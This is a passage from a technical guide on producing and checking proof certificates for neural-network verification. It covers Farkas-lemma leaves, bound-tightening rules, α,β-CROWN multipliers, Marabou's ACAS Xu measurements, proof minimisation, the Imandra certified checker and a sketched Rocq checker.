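The largest possible total is −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2. All three cases are impossible, so the answer UNSAT was right.

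### Why w can come from inexact arithmetic

Marabou computes w in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, but the result can still be a valid proof. An equation stays true when both sides are multiplied by any number, positive or negative, so rounding cannot make a multiplier incorrect. The checker computes the combined sum itself from the original equations and only has to test whether that sum is always negative.

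Suppose rounding changed the last vector to (−2.001, 1, 0, −2, 0). The b₁ terms no longer cancel, and the sum becomes −2.001x₁ + 2.001x₂ + 0.001b₁ − b₂. Since b₁ is at most 4, the largest value of the sum is −4.002 + 2.001 + 0.004 = −1.997. This is still negative, so the proof is still valid.

The checker can do this calculation without rounding, because every finite floating-point number exactly equals a fraction. The 64-bit number nearest to 0.1, for example, is 3,602,879,701,896,397 divided by 2⁵⁵. If Marabou rounded a multiplier of 0.1 to this number, the checker uses the fraction as the multiplier, and the small difference from 0.1 doesn't matter.

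Rounding can still invalidate a certificate. The largest value might be so close to zero that a small error makes it positive, or a leftover term might involve a variable with a very large range. If b₁ had no upper bound, 0.001b₁ would have no largest value and the checker would have to reject the vector. A rejection means only that this certificate doesn't prove the property, which may still be true.

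*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses another common form of the lemma, in which all the constraints are inequalities. The multipliers then can't be negative and must make every variable cancel exactly, so even a leftover 0.001b₁ would invalidate the proof. A checker can convert one form into the other, as Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) show in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. The coefficients that w produces determine how many times to add each bound. In the first leaf, w gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁, which equals 0. Adding x₁ − 2, 1 − x₂ and −b₁, none of which can be negative, cancels every variable and leaves −1, a contradiction. The checker calculates these extra multipliers exactly from w, so the variables cancel exactly even if w was rounded.

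### Bounds tightened during the search

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so verifiers do much of their work by tightening bounds instead. A leaf may therefore depend on a bound that appears in neither the query nor the splits, and the certificate has to justify that bound.

Many of these bounds follow from the equations. The vector for the case where both ReLUs are active can be built up in this way:

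1. Equation 1 gives b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. The vector for this bound is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Equation 4 then gives f₁ ≥ 1. Adding that equation makes the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
3. Equation 2 then gives b₂ ≤ −2. Its vector is −2 times the previous one plus (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), or (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

The split requires b₂ ≥ 0, which contradicts step 3. When a variable's bounds contradict each other, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's vector gives a vector for the contradiction. Here the lower bound came directly from the split and its vector is all zeros, so the leaf's vector is the one in step 3.

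Each of these vectors shows how a bound follows directly from the bounds of the query and the splits, without recording the intermediate steps. Marabou therefore stores only two vectors per variable, even if it tightens bounds thousands of times. To check the bound on b₂, the checker adds the vector's sum, −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂, to b₂. Since that sum is 0, b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2.

Other bounds depend on the ReLU itself, which is not one of the equations. For these, the certificate contains a *bound-tightening lemma*, made up of a vector that proves one bound and the name of a rule that derives another from it. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules. Isac and colleagues use five for f = max(b, 0):

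| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| f ≥ t, where t is positive | b ≥ t |
| b ≥ t, where t is positive | f ≥ t |
| f ≤ t | b ≤ t |
| b ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 |
| b ≤ t, where t is positive | f ≤ t |

With such lemmas, the toy query needs no splits, so its certificate consists of two lemmas and one leaf. Equation 1 gives b₁ ≥ 1, and a ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so f₁ ≥ 1. Equation 2 then gives b₂ ≤ −2, and a ReLU turns negative inputs into 0, so f₂ ≤ 0. Equation 3 now gives the contradiction, since y is at least 0.25.

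Each lemma may rely only on the lemmas before it. Otherwise, the proof could be circular, with b ≥ 1 derived from f ≥ 1 and f ≥ 1 derived from b ≥ 1.

### The checking algorithm

In the tree above, making a ReLU active adds an equation, so different leaves have vectors of different lengths. Later versions of Marabou avoid this by adding a variable a = f − b for each ReLU, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. This variable is never negative and is 0 when the ReLU is active. A split then changes only bounds, so A stays the same throughout the tree.

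The following pseudocode uses that encoding. `highest` is the largest value of a sum within the current bounds.

```
check(network, property, tree):
    A, l, u, relus := encode(network, property)
    return check_node(l, u, tree)

check_node(l, u, node):
    for each lemma in node, in order:
        if its rule is not on the list, or does not fit
           a ReLU in relus: return false
        if not proves(lemma.w, lemma.known_bound, l, u): return false
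        tighten l or u with the bound that the rule gives

    if node is a leaf:
        if it names a variable x: return l[x] > u[x]
        return highest(node.w · A, l, u) < 0

    (b, f, a) := the ReLU that node splits on
    if it is not in relus: return false
    active   := (l, u) with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 added
    inactive := (l, u) with b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 added
    return check_node(active, node.first)
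       and check_node(inactive, node.second)

highest(c, l, u):
    return the sum of c[i]·u[i] where c[i] > 0
                  and c[i]·l[i] where c[i] < 0

proves(w, "x[k] ≤ t", l, u):
    c := w · A
    c[k] := c[k] + 1
    return highest(c, l, u) ≤ t
```

Lower bounds work the same way with the signs reversed. The program only adds, multiplies and compares numbers, so exact fractions are easy to use, although they are slower than floating-point numbers.

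If `check_node` returns true, no values satisfy the equations, the ReLUs and the current bounds. At a leaf, this is the Farkas lemma or a plain clash between two bounds. A lemma can't exclude a real solution, because its rule holds for every ReLU. At a split, b is either at least 0 or at most 0, so any solution would also be a solution of one of the two smaller cases, and the checker has found both impossible. (Desmartin and colleagues proved parts of this argument in Imandra, which a later section covers.)

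The pseudocode computes the bounds for both cases of a split itself. If it copied them from the certificate without checking them, a faulty verifier could split into b ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0.1 and miss the values between 0 and 0.1. It could also add an unrelated restriction, such as x₁ ≤ 2.5, to one of the cases.

The same danger exists at the root. `encode` has to build the equations and bounds from the network file and the property. If the checker takes them from the verifier instead, it can accept a valid proof about the wrong query. For example, if the root includes the impossible bound b₁ ≤ 0.5 from the previous section, the vector (−1, 0, 0) gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ ≤ −0.5, which completes a certificate with one leaf.

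To avoid this problem, the checker can start with only the bounds in the property and the facts that f and a are never negative. The certificate then has to derive everything else, such as b₁ ≤ 4, which is easy to derive using equation 1. A property that compiles to several queries needs a tree for each, so the car's ψ needs two.

### Linear bounds with multipliers

α,β-CROWN doesn't keep a table of equations, so a certificate for one of its answers looks different. It replaces each ReLU whose input can have either sign with two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below. It then works backwards through the network, substituting these lines, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. The last step resembles the check at a Farkas leaf, with each input placed at whichever end of its range is worse.

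Take a network with one input b between −1 and 3, a ReLU f = max(b, 0), and the output f − 0.5b. The line above the ReLU passes through its two endpoints, (−1, 0) and (3, 3), so f ≤ 0.75b + 0.75. The line below can be αb for any α from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at least (α − 0.5)b, and the choice of α determines how useful this is:

| α | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
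| 0.5 | 0 |

The output is 0 when b = 0, so 0.5 is the best choice. The basic CROWN method chooses 0 or 1 by a simple rule, while α-CROWN searches for a better value. As with w, the search can be inexact, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

*Certified but Private* (2026), which uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify such bounds, checks that each upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and that each lower line passes through zero with an allowed slope. Checking the upper line at two points is enough because a ReLU bends only upwards. A line slightly above both points would also be a valid upper bound, so a checker could allow for a rounded slope.

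Splits add a second kind of multiplier, β. In the active case, b ≥ 0 and the output is 0.5b. The original range of b alone gives a lower bound of −0.5. Since βb ≥ 0 in this case for any β ≥ 0, any lower bound on 0.5b − βb is also a lower bound on the output. With β = 0.5, this bound is 0. The checker must reject negative values of β because β multiplies an inequality, whereas an entry of w can have either sign.

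The certificate for a leaf would then contain the α and β values and the input range of every ReLU. These ranges need proofs too. If b could reach −2 in the example, the "upper" line would be at −0.75 there, below the ReLU's true value of 0. A checker can prove the ranges layer by layer, using the lines for earlier layers to bound the inputs of later ones.

The outer structure is still a tree. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as having a dual certificate, a set of multipliers that proves a bound, at each node of a search that divides up the problem. The verifier therefore already computes most of what a proof tree needs, but it would have to save these results. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in Lean, has a mode in which Lean checks an outside verifier's bound or certificate against the network's definition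 in Lean.

### Smooth activations

Isac and colleagues left activation functions such as tanh for future work. Their method extends to any activation function made of straight pieces, but tanh is curved everywhere, so splitting it into cases never produces linear equations.

A certificate can still enclose the curve between lines. For b between 0 and 1, tanh(b) is at most b and at least 0.76b. The lower line is valid because the curve bends downwards on this range and tanh(1), about 0.7616, is above 0.76. But tanh(1) is irrational, so the checker needs a proven method of bounding it with fractions, much as CoqInterval bounded the exponentials in the vancomycin proof. If the range includes both negative and positive inputs, the curve bends both ways, so comparing the endpoints is not enough.

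At b = 1, these two lines are 0.24 apart. Splitting the range at 0.5 allows a closer fit, since 0.92b is a valid lower line for the first half and is never more than 0.04 below the upper line there. α,β-CROWN similarly splits the inputs of the whole network. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it computes a linear lower bound over a box of inputs and, if the minimum of that bound is inconclusive, divides the box and tries again. The checker then has to confirm that the small boxes cover the original one and that the linear bound for each is valid.

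A search over ReLU cases must eventually end because the number of cases is finite. Dividing boxes may never end if the property holds with no margin, because the lines get closer to the curve but may never touch it at the points where the property only just holds. The number of boxes also rises steeply with the number of inputs, as does the number of points in a test grid.

### Why certificates can grow exponentially

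A proof tree with k splits has k + 1 leaves, and the vector at each leaf has up to one entry per equation. Checking one leaf is quick, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that the number of splits in Marabou's proofs could be exponential in the number of neurons.

The proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for a simple network. Suppose a network takes n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and outputs the sum of their absolute values, using |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The output can't exceed n, so a query for an output of at least n + 0.5 should return UNSAT. But if the verifier hasn't split on the sign of an input x, the bounds allow both of its ReLUs to be 1 at once, for a total of 2, although |x| is at most 1. Splitting on x corrects this only for x. The five lemma rules can handle one unsplit input but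 not two, so every leaf must come after at least n − 1 splits. The tree therefore has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves, which is over a billion for 31 inputs.

CROWN's upper lines settle the same query without any splits, so the certificate needs only one leaf. They give max(x, 0) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(−x, 0) ≤ (1 − x)/2, and the right sides add up to 1, so each input contributes at most 1. The five rules can't produce these lines, because each rule bounds a single variable by a number. The size of a certificate therefore depends on which rules the checker accepts as well as on the network. Adding rules can make certificates much shorter, but it also makes the checker longer and harder to trust. For the complexity reasons given in the first section, no set of rules is likely to keep every certificate short.

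Real certificates can be large even when they are far below the worst-case size. For collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, Isac and colleagues reported in 2025 an average of about 302,000 vectors per proof. Most of these vectors belonged to lemmas that the proofs didn't need. To remove those lemmas, the verifier starts at a leaf and checks the coefficients in its sum. The sum uses only a variable's upper bound if the coefficient is positive, and only its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. The verifier traces those bounds back to the lemmas that produced them, repeats the process for each lemma, and deletes the lemmas it didn't reach.

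It can sometimes delete a lemma that a leaf uses. Suppose the largest value at a leaf is −2, and one lemma lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. If that variable has coefficient 1, the largest value without the lemma is −1, which is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma. Across six sets of benchmarks, the best methods reduced the average number of vectors by 37% to 82%. But they remove only lemmas, so they don't reduce the number of leaves in the tree.

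## Getting certificates out of real verifiers

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that "only a handful" of neural-network verifiers can produce certificates. Each of these tools has its own format, so a checker for one can't read the output of another. The measurements below come from Marabou. It needs few computing resources to produce certificates for small controllers, but on networks with a hundred or more ReLUs it has often run out of memory before finishing one.

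### Support by tool

Marabou has produced certificates for ReLU networks since 2022. The 2025 experiments on proof minimisation also included LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with 0, and maxpool, which takes the largest of several values. Marabou can also analyse tanh and sigmoid, but its published proof method doesn't cover them.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes certificates as an optional mode that works with only some of the tool's features. The mode did not support parallel solving. It also lacks support for bounds from abstract interpretation, which Isac and colleagues still listed as future work in 2025. Marabou normally computes these bounds every time its search reaches a new case, so a run with proofs loses one of its main shortcuts.

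Picid, a newer verifier from the same group, uses proofs to speed up the search. The Farkas vector at a leaf shows which bounds the contradiction needs. If the contradiction depends on only two of the ten splits above the leaf, the verifier can record that pair of ReLU states as impossible and skip every later case that contains it. This is called clause learning, and Isac and colleagues had suggested using certificates for it in 2022.

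NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools in VNN-COMP 2026, did not originally produce certificates. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the paper that introduced it, listed proof generation as future work. At NeurIPS 2025, its developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented a proof system called APTP in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Their claim that an UNSAT result currently comes with "no evidence" is true of most tools but not of Marabou.

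Anyone who relies on α,β-CROWN should check whether the current release can save its multipliers to a file and, if so, which program checks that file. VNN-COMP gives developers little reason to add this feature, because an UNSAT answer can earn full points without a certificate, and producing a certificate takes time.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

The first measurements used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested four properties of each network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them and produced a certificate for each.

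Wu and colleagues repeated this result in 2024, reporting certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks. Marabou had not returned UNSAT on the other 67, so it had nothing to certify for them, and 63% is not its success rate at producing certificates.

Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The group ran these tests with Marabou's unsupported bound-tightening methods switched off, so the 5.7% seems to include only the time spent recording the proof and to exclude the slowdown from switching those methods off.

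The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected only 77. But a certificate is valid only if all its leaves are, and the 77 failures were spread over 16 certificates, so about one certificate in seven was invalid as first written. Most of these had only a few bad leaves. One query had many, perhaps because its equations contained very small coefficients.

The group then ran cvc5, an SMT solver (a general program for deciding logical formulas that include arithmetic), on each rejected leaf. It found all 77 cases impossible, in under 20 seconds each. cvc5's results therefore agreed with Marabou's UNSAT answers, even where Marabou's certificates were wrong.

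Marabou preprocessed each query before starting the certificate, so the certificate shows only that the preprocessed query has no solution. In version 2.0, preprocessing tightens bounds, replaces some ReLUs with linear equations, merges variables that are always equal and removes constants. If it wrongly treated a ReLU as inactive, every leaf of the proof tree could pass the check and Marabou's answer could still be false.

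Users can close part of this gap by writing a short program that starts from the input bounds in the property and computes bounds for each layer in exact fractions. A preprocessed bound is safe if the program finds one at least as tight. The merged variables and any bounds that Marabou derived backwards from the output would need separate checks.

The acceptance figures also depend on a checker that is part of Marabou itself. According to Wu and colleagues, a "formally verified and precise" checker was still under development in 2024.

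### How large the certificates are

The 2022 figures give about 12,900 leaves per certificate. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden nodes and five outputs, which gives 305 equations. With one multiplier per equation at each leaf, a certificate would contain nearly 4 million numbers.

This estimate is far too low because lemmas need vectors too. The 2025 average of about 302,000 vectors per certificate includes both. Marabou's newer encoding also adds an equation for each ReLU, for a total of 605. With one number per equation, the vectors contain about 183 million numbers, or 1.5 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Many of the numbers are zero and preprocessing removes some equations, so a compressed file could be much smaller.

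Even that average covers only the 82 UNSAT queries that every version of the tool could finish, so it leaves out the hardest ones. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour limit, the version without minimisation ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries and never ran out of time. Queries that end in SAT use this memory too, because Marabou has to build the proof before it reaches an answer.

### What minimisation saves

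Marabou can minimise a proof during the search: once it has finished with part of the tree, it deletes the unused lemmas from that part. Isac and colleagues tested this on six sets of benchmarks, with these averages for one of their two most thorough methods:

| Benchmark | Activation nodes | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
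| Control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| Digit recognition | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Wine classification | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 0.96 s |

On ACAS Xu, this method reduced memory failures from 57 to 11 and raised the number of certified UNSAT answers from 82 to 104. A simpler method, which only traces which lemmas the leaves depend on, certified 107 and never ran out of memory, although its certificates were about 12% larger. The remaining 29 queries timed out.

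Checking can take longer than the search. For the digit networks before minimisation, checking took 1,633 seconds and the search took 1,278. Each vector took about 150 times as long to check as one for ACAS Xu. This is probably mainly because the checker has to combine rows of weights, and a fully connected network of this size has about 570,000 weights, compared with 13,000 for ACAS Xu. Minimisation slowed the search by 24% but cut the total time for searching and checking from about 2,900 seconds to 1,850.

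Minimisation helped less with the memory problem on the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer. With two gigabytes of memory, Marabou failed on 272 of 1,080 queries before minimisation and 208 afterwards.

The robot controllers are the closest match to the car in the crosswind. They have nine inputs and 32 ReLUs, and Marabou produced certificates for all 214 UNSAT queries within two gigabytes. A minimised certificate for one of them would have about 540,000 numbers, or four megabytes. The car's controller has only two inputs, so a network of similar size should be at least as easy to handle.

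These results show Marabou in a favourable light. The group says it included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version "reasonably scales", which implies that the others were too hard for that version.

### Proofs about a simpler network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (June 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network, which would also reduce the number of leaves.

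Suppose two hidden nodes always have values between 0.2 and 0.3, and the output adds 2 times the first and 3 times the second. Together they contribute between 1 and 1.5. The smaller network drops both nodes and adds an unknown number between 1 and 1.5 to the output. Its possible outputs include every output of the original, so if they all satisfy the property, the original network does too.

The certificate then has two parts. The first shows that the smaller network covers the original, and the checker can confirm this by recomputing the ranges layer by layer. The second is an ordinary Marabou certificate for the smaller network, with each unknown number as an extra input. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original doesn't, the verifier restores some nodes and tries again.

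The proposal is work in progress, with no implementation or measurements. Its proofs should be smaller because the networks are smaller, but the wider ranges may force more splits or more restored nodes. Nobody knows yet which effect is larger on a network like ACAS Xu.

### Certificates built from smaller ones

Gokavarapu (December 2025) instead gives every step of the verifier's reasoning its own certificate in exact fractions. One certificate might prove that a node is at most 1/8, and another that a second node is also at most 1/8. Adding them proves that the nodes' sum is at most 1/4, and later steps can use that bound without repeating the work.

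The paper also proves that a contradiction between linear inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. For a whole ACAS Xu network this bound helps little, because the inputs, outputs and both sides of each ReLU make about 610 variables, and Marabou's vectors have only 605 entries.

The limit is more useful at a leaf where the splits have fixed every ReLU. Each node is then a linear function of the five inputs, plus a constant, so six inequalities are enough. But the checker would have to work out those functions itself, in exact arithmetic. Also, many leaves still have ReLUs that the splits haven't fixed.

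The paper's worked examples have only one or two ReLUs, so they don't show how the method performs at scale. Its checks are simple enough to use in a new checker, but Marabou's existing proof mode is a better starting point for a practitioner with a deadline.

### When a leaf fails

The best repair for a rejected leaf is to find a better vector. If the leaf's linear constraints have no solution, a linear-programming solver that uses exact fractions can find a valid vector. This adds nothing to the trusted base, because the checker tests the new vector in the same way as the old one.

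Using cvc5, as Isac and colleagues did in 2022, is easier, but a user who accepts its answer without a proof must trust cvc5 for that leaf. Isac and colleagues suggest using an SMT solver that produces proofs and inserting its proof into the tree. The checker must then be able to check that solver's proofs too, or the user must trust a second checker.

The exact solver may instead find a solution to the leaf's constraints. If the solution violates a ReLU constraint that the tree has not yet split on, the user can split on that ReLU and certify the two smaller cases. If the solution satisfies every ReLU constraint and lies within the original bounds, it is a real counterexample and Marabou's UNSAT result was wrong. Running the network on that input should confirm this.

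The checker would lose its guarantee if it accepted a leaf whenever the largest value of the combined sum was below 0.000001 rather than below zero. A vector of all zeros gives a sum of exactly 0, so this more tolerant checker would accept it at every leaf of every query, including queries with counterexamples.

### When there is no certificate

If the first verifier can't produce certificates, the team can rerun the query in Marabou's proof mode. The first run is still useful because a fast verifier can find counterexamples, which saves many slow runs on networks that fail. Only the certificate counts as evidence, so the fast verifier is not part of the trusted base.

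A query that runs out of time or memory may become manageable if it is split into smaller queries. Each of the car's two queries covers a square of possible readings. Cutting the square into 16 smaller ones gives 32 queries, which can run on separate machines even though Marabou's proof mode doesn't support parallel solving. The proof must then also show that the 16 squares cover the original, which is easy to do in Rocq. In the digit experiments, Isac and colleagues split each query into nine, one for each wrong digit.

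If Marabou certifies only 15 of the 16 squares, the proof can use those 15 certificates, and the axiom needs to cover only the last square. But the final theorem still depends on the verifier's result for that square being correct. Retraining a smaller network may avoid the axiom, but the controller may be less capable.

Marabou sometimes can't finish without a bound-tightening method that proof mode switches off. The user can treat that method's results as suggestions and prove the important ones separately. Suppose the method gives an upper bound of 2 on a node's input. The user can then run Marabou in proof mode to check whether the input can reach 2.01. This query involves only the part of the network before that node, so it is often much easier than the original. If the result is UNSAT and its certificate passes the checker, the main proof can start from the bound 2.01. The unsupported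 method stays outside the trusted base, but the checker must be able to combine the two certificates.

The alternative is to give the checker a rule for the method, such as one for CROWN's upper lines. This suits a team that needs hundreds of such bounds, but a mistake in the new rule could make the checker accept a false proof.

Leaving the method on without proving its bounds requires the most trust, because the certificate then depends on those bounds as assumptions and the code that computed them becomes part of the trusted base.

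## Checking certificates inside a proof assistant

A certificate shifts trust from the verifier to the checker. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error or a coding mistake could make it accept an invalid certificate. Reflection addresses this by writing the checker in a proof assistant, proving that it accepts only valid certificates, and running it there. If the assistant also has a definition of the network, ψ becomes a theorem and the proof no longer needs an axiom about the network. A proved checker exists in Imandra, but nobody seems to have published work that combines reflection with a definition of the network for a Marabou certificate.

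### The Imandra checker

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a checker for Marabou's proof trees. Because every Imandra definition is executable, the program they ran is the same one they proved correct. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the result. Komendantskaya calls this checker the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

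The checker uses the Farkas lemma in a form that suits Imandra's automation. It turns each equation into a linear polynomial p that must equal 0 and each bound into a linear polynomial q that must be at least 0. A valid certificate combines these so that every variable cancels and a negative constant remains.

The proof rests on two lemmas. The first is that a valid certificate evaluates to a negative number whatever values the variables take. The second is that its value can't be negative at a solution, because each p is 0 and each q is at least 0. With their supporting lemmas, they take nearly 200 lines. The group proved only this direction of the Farkas lemma. The converse, that every impossible set of linear constraints has a certificate, isn't needed to trust the checker when it accepts a certificate.

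The connection between the polynomials and Marabou's matrix and lists of bounds is obvious on paper, but proving it in Imandra required extra lemmas. These relate the polynomial for a bound, which picks out one variable by its position in a list, to the test that all variables are within their bounds, which works through the list from the front.

The group had to prove that a split in the tree never loses a solution. An error in the published text shows why a machine should check such proofs. The printed lemma for ReLU splits sets the *upper* bound of the ReLU's input to 0 in the active case, which would exclude every positive input. The printed code correctly sets the lower bound to 0. Imandra checked the code, so the misprint does not affect the proof.

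The code overwrites old bounds even when they are tighter. In the toy query, b₁ has a lower bound of 1, and the active case would loosen it to 0. This can make the checker reject a valid certificate, but not accept an invalid one.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for a query, the query has no solution. It assumes that the lists and the matrix have matching sizes and that every split refers to a ReLU in the query, which the program also tests. In their May 2024 preprint, Desmartin and colleagues had proved only the core of the checker and left full soundness for later, so the 2025 version is the right one to cite for this result.

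The Imandra code includes Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas, but the soundness theorem doesn't cover them yet. In the printed listing, the main function receives the lemmas stored at each node and ignores them, so it would reject a certificate that needed one. Desmartin and colleagues therefore switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments. This is practical for small networks, but they describe the lemmas as key to handling larger ones.

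The missing proof should be straightforward. Each of the five ReLU rules follows from a short case analysis. For example, if max(b, 0) ≥ t and t is positive, then b can't be negative, so b ≥ t. Most of the work would be in carrying the tightened bounds through the induction over the tree.

The larger gap is that the theorem covers only a list of equations, bounds and ReLUs, not the network itself. If Marabou had parsed the ONNX file incorrectly or recorded an impossible bound before starting the certificate, the theorem would still hold, but for the wrong query. The group plans to extend the theorem to the network and its property, and then, through a certified compiler, to specification languages such as Vehicle.

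A user also has to trust Imandra. Its proof search follows the Boyer–Moore tradition of the prover ACL2, which relies more on powerful automation than on a small kernel. A reviewer used to Rocq's small kernel should ask how much of that automation could cause Imandra to accept a false lemma if it had a bug.

### The price of exact arithmetic

Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on certificates for a network that predicts vehicle collisions and for the robot controllers from the previous section. These are the average times:

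| | Collision prediction (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Imandra was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. But because the search itself takes several seconds, searching and then checking in Imandra took less than six times as long as searching alone. The 2024 preprint reported about 106 seconds for Imandra and 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker.

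Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so exact arithmetic exposed no errors on these benchmarks. The benefit of the extra time is a proof that the checker is sound.

These certificates were all smaller than five megabytes. The group left out 17 larger ones from the first set and 33 from the second. The average ACAS Xu certificate before minimisation would be about 1.5 gigabytes, or 300 times the limit. If checking time grew in proportion to size, checking one would take at least two hours, and memory might run out first.

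The checker is probably slow partly because of how it stores vectors. It uses lists, which are convenient for induction but slow to search, because the program has to pass 399 entries to reach the 400th. Most entries are also zero, so storing only the nonzero ones would save time and memory. Desmartin and colleagues suggest such a change but haven't measured its effect on this checker.

### The same method in Rocq

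Desmartin and colleagues say others could replicate the checker in Isabelle/HOL, ACL2, Lean, PVS or Rocq. No checker for Marabou's certificates seems to have appeared in Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. In August 2026, Daggitt and colleagues still listed connecting Vehicle to proof-producing verifiers as future work.

In Rocq, the work would start with data types for certificates, which can closely follow the Imandra ones. `Q` is Rocq's type of fractions:

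```
Inductive split :=
  | Relu (b f a : nat)
  | Single (x : nat) (k : Q).

Inductive tree :=
  | Leaf (w : list Q)
  | Node (s : split) (left right : tree).
```

`Single` divides a query at a value k of one variable, which Marabou sometimes does instead of splitting on a ReLU. A query is a record with the matrix, the two lists of bounds and the list of ReLUs. The checker is then a function `check` that takes a query and a tree and returns true or false, and the central theorem states that an accepted query has no solution:

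```
Theorem check_sound : forall q t,
  check q t = true -> forall v, ~ solution q v.
```

The user proves this once for all networks. The query and the certificate contain fractions, but v should be a list of real numbers because ψ covers every real input.

For a particular query and certificate, the remaining proof is a calculation:

```
Lemma no_solution_1 : forall v, ~ solution query1 v.
Proof.
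  apply (check_sound query1 tree1).
  vm_compute. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The first tactic leaves the goal `check query1 tree1 = true`, and the second runs the checker. If the result is true, the goal becomes `true = true`, which `reflexivity` proves. If it is false, the proof fails and Rocq adds nothing to the theory.

The user still has to connect the query to the network. For the car, whose ψ compiles to two queries, the connecting lemma would be:

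```
Lemma violation_gives_solution : forall x,
  safeInput x -> ~ safeOutput x ->
  (exists v, solution query1 v) \/
  (exists v, solution query2 v).
```

To prove it, the user takes an input that violates ψ, runs the network on it, and lists the value of every node. Those values must satisfy the query's equations, ReLUs and bounds. In the toy network, the inputs 2.5 and 0 give b₁ = f₁ = 2.5, b₂ = −5 and f₂ = y = 0, which satisfy all three equations.

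ψ then follows by contradiction. If some input violated it, one of the two queries would have a solution, but the checker has shown that neither does. The result can have exactly the same statement as the exported axiom `safe`, so the proof about wind and velocity doesn't have to change.

The safest design is to build the queries in Rocq, with a function `encode` that takes a network and a property. The user proves the connecting lemma once for `encode`. This removes Vehicle's query compiler and Marabou's file reader and preprocessor from the trusted base for ψ, because a mistake in any of them would only produce a certificate that doesn't match Rocq's query.

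Marabou may renumber, merge or remove variables before it starts the proof, so a small program would have to translate the certificate back to the original variables. This program doesn't need to be proved correct, because `check` examines its output. The certificate may also depend on bounds for hidden nodes that Marabou computed at the start. Rocq can compute its own bounds with a function that the user has proved correct.

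### What runs the checker

Rocq's kernel can evaluate `check` with its ordinary rules, but this is slow for large calculations. The faster methods require more trust:

| Method | What it adds to the trusted base | Where an auditor would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, ordinary evaluation | Nothing | – |
| Rocq, `vm_compute` | A bytecode compiler and virtual machine | In the proof script |
| Rocq, `native_compute` | A translation to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | In the proof script |
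| Lean, `decide` | Nothing | – |
| Lean, `native_decide` | Lean's compiler and runtime | `#print axioms` |
| Isabelle, `eval` | The code generator and the ML compiler | `thm_oracles` |

`Print Assumptions` doesn't report either of the fast methods in Rocq, so a reviewer who cares about the difference should search the proof scripts for them. A user can develop the proof with `native_compute` and then do a final, slower run with one of the other methods.

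How a checker represents numbers can matter as much as the method it uses. When Rocq adds two ordinary fractions, it multiplies the denominators and doesn't simplify the result. A sum of 100 terms with 50-bit denominators could end up with a 5,000-bit denominator. Weights and multipliers that started as floating-point numbers all have powers of 2 as denominators, so the checker can avoid this growth by storing whole numbers over a common power of 2. The product of a 24-bit weight and a 53-bit multiplier then needs at most 77 bits before any addition.

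Gokavarapu describes another way to keep numbers small, which is to clear the denominators in each inequality and divide by the greatest common divisor. The procedure never changes the signs of the coefficients, because that would reverse the inequality. Gokavarapu proves on paper that the procedure preserves the solution set, and the argument is simple enough to repeat in Rocq.

### Precedents

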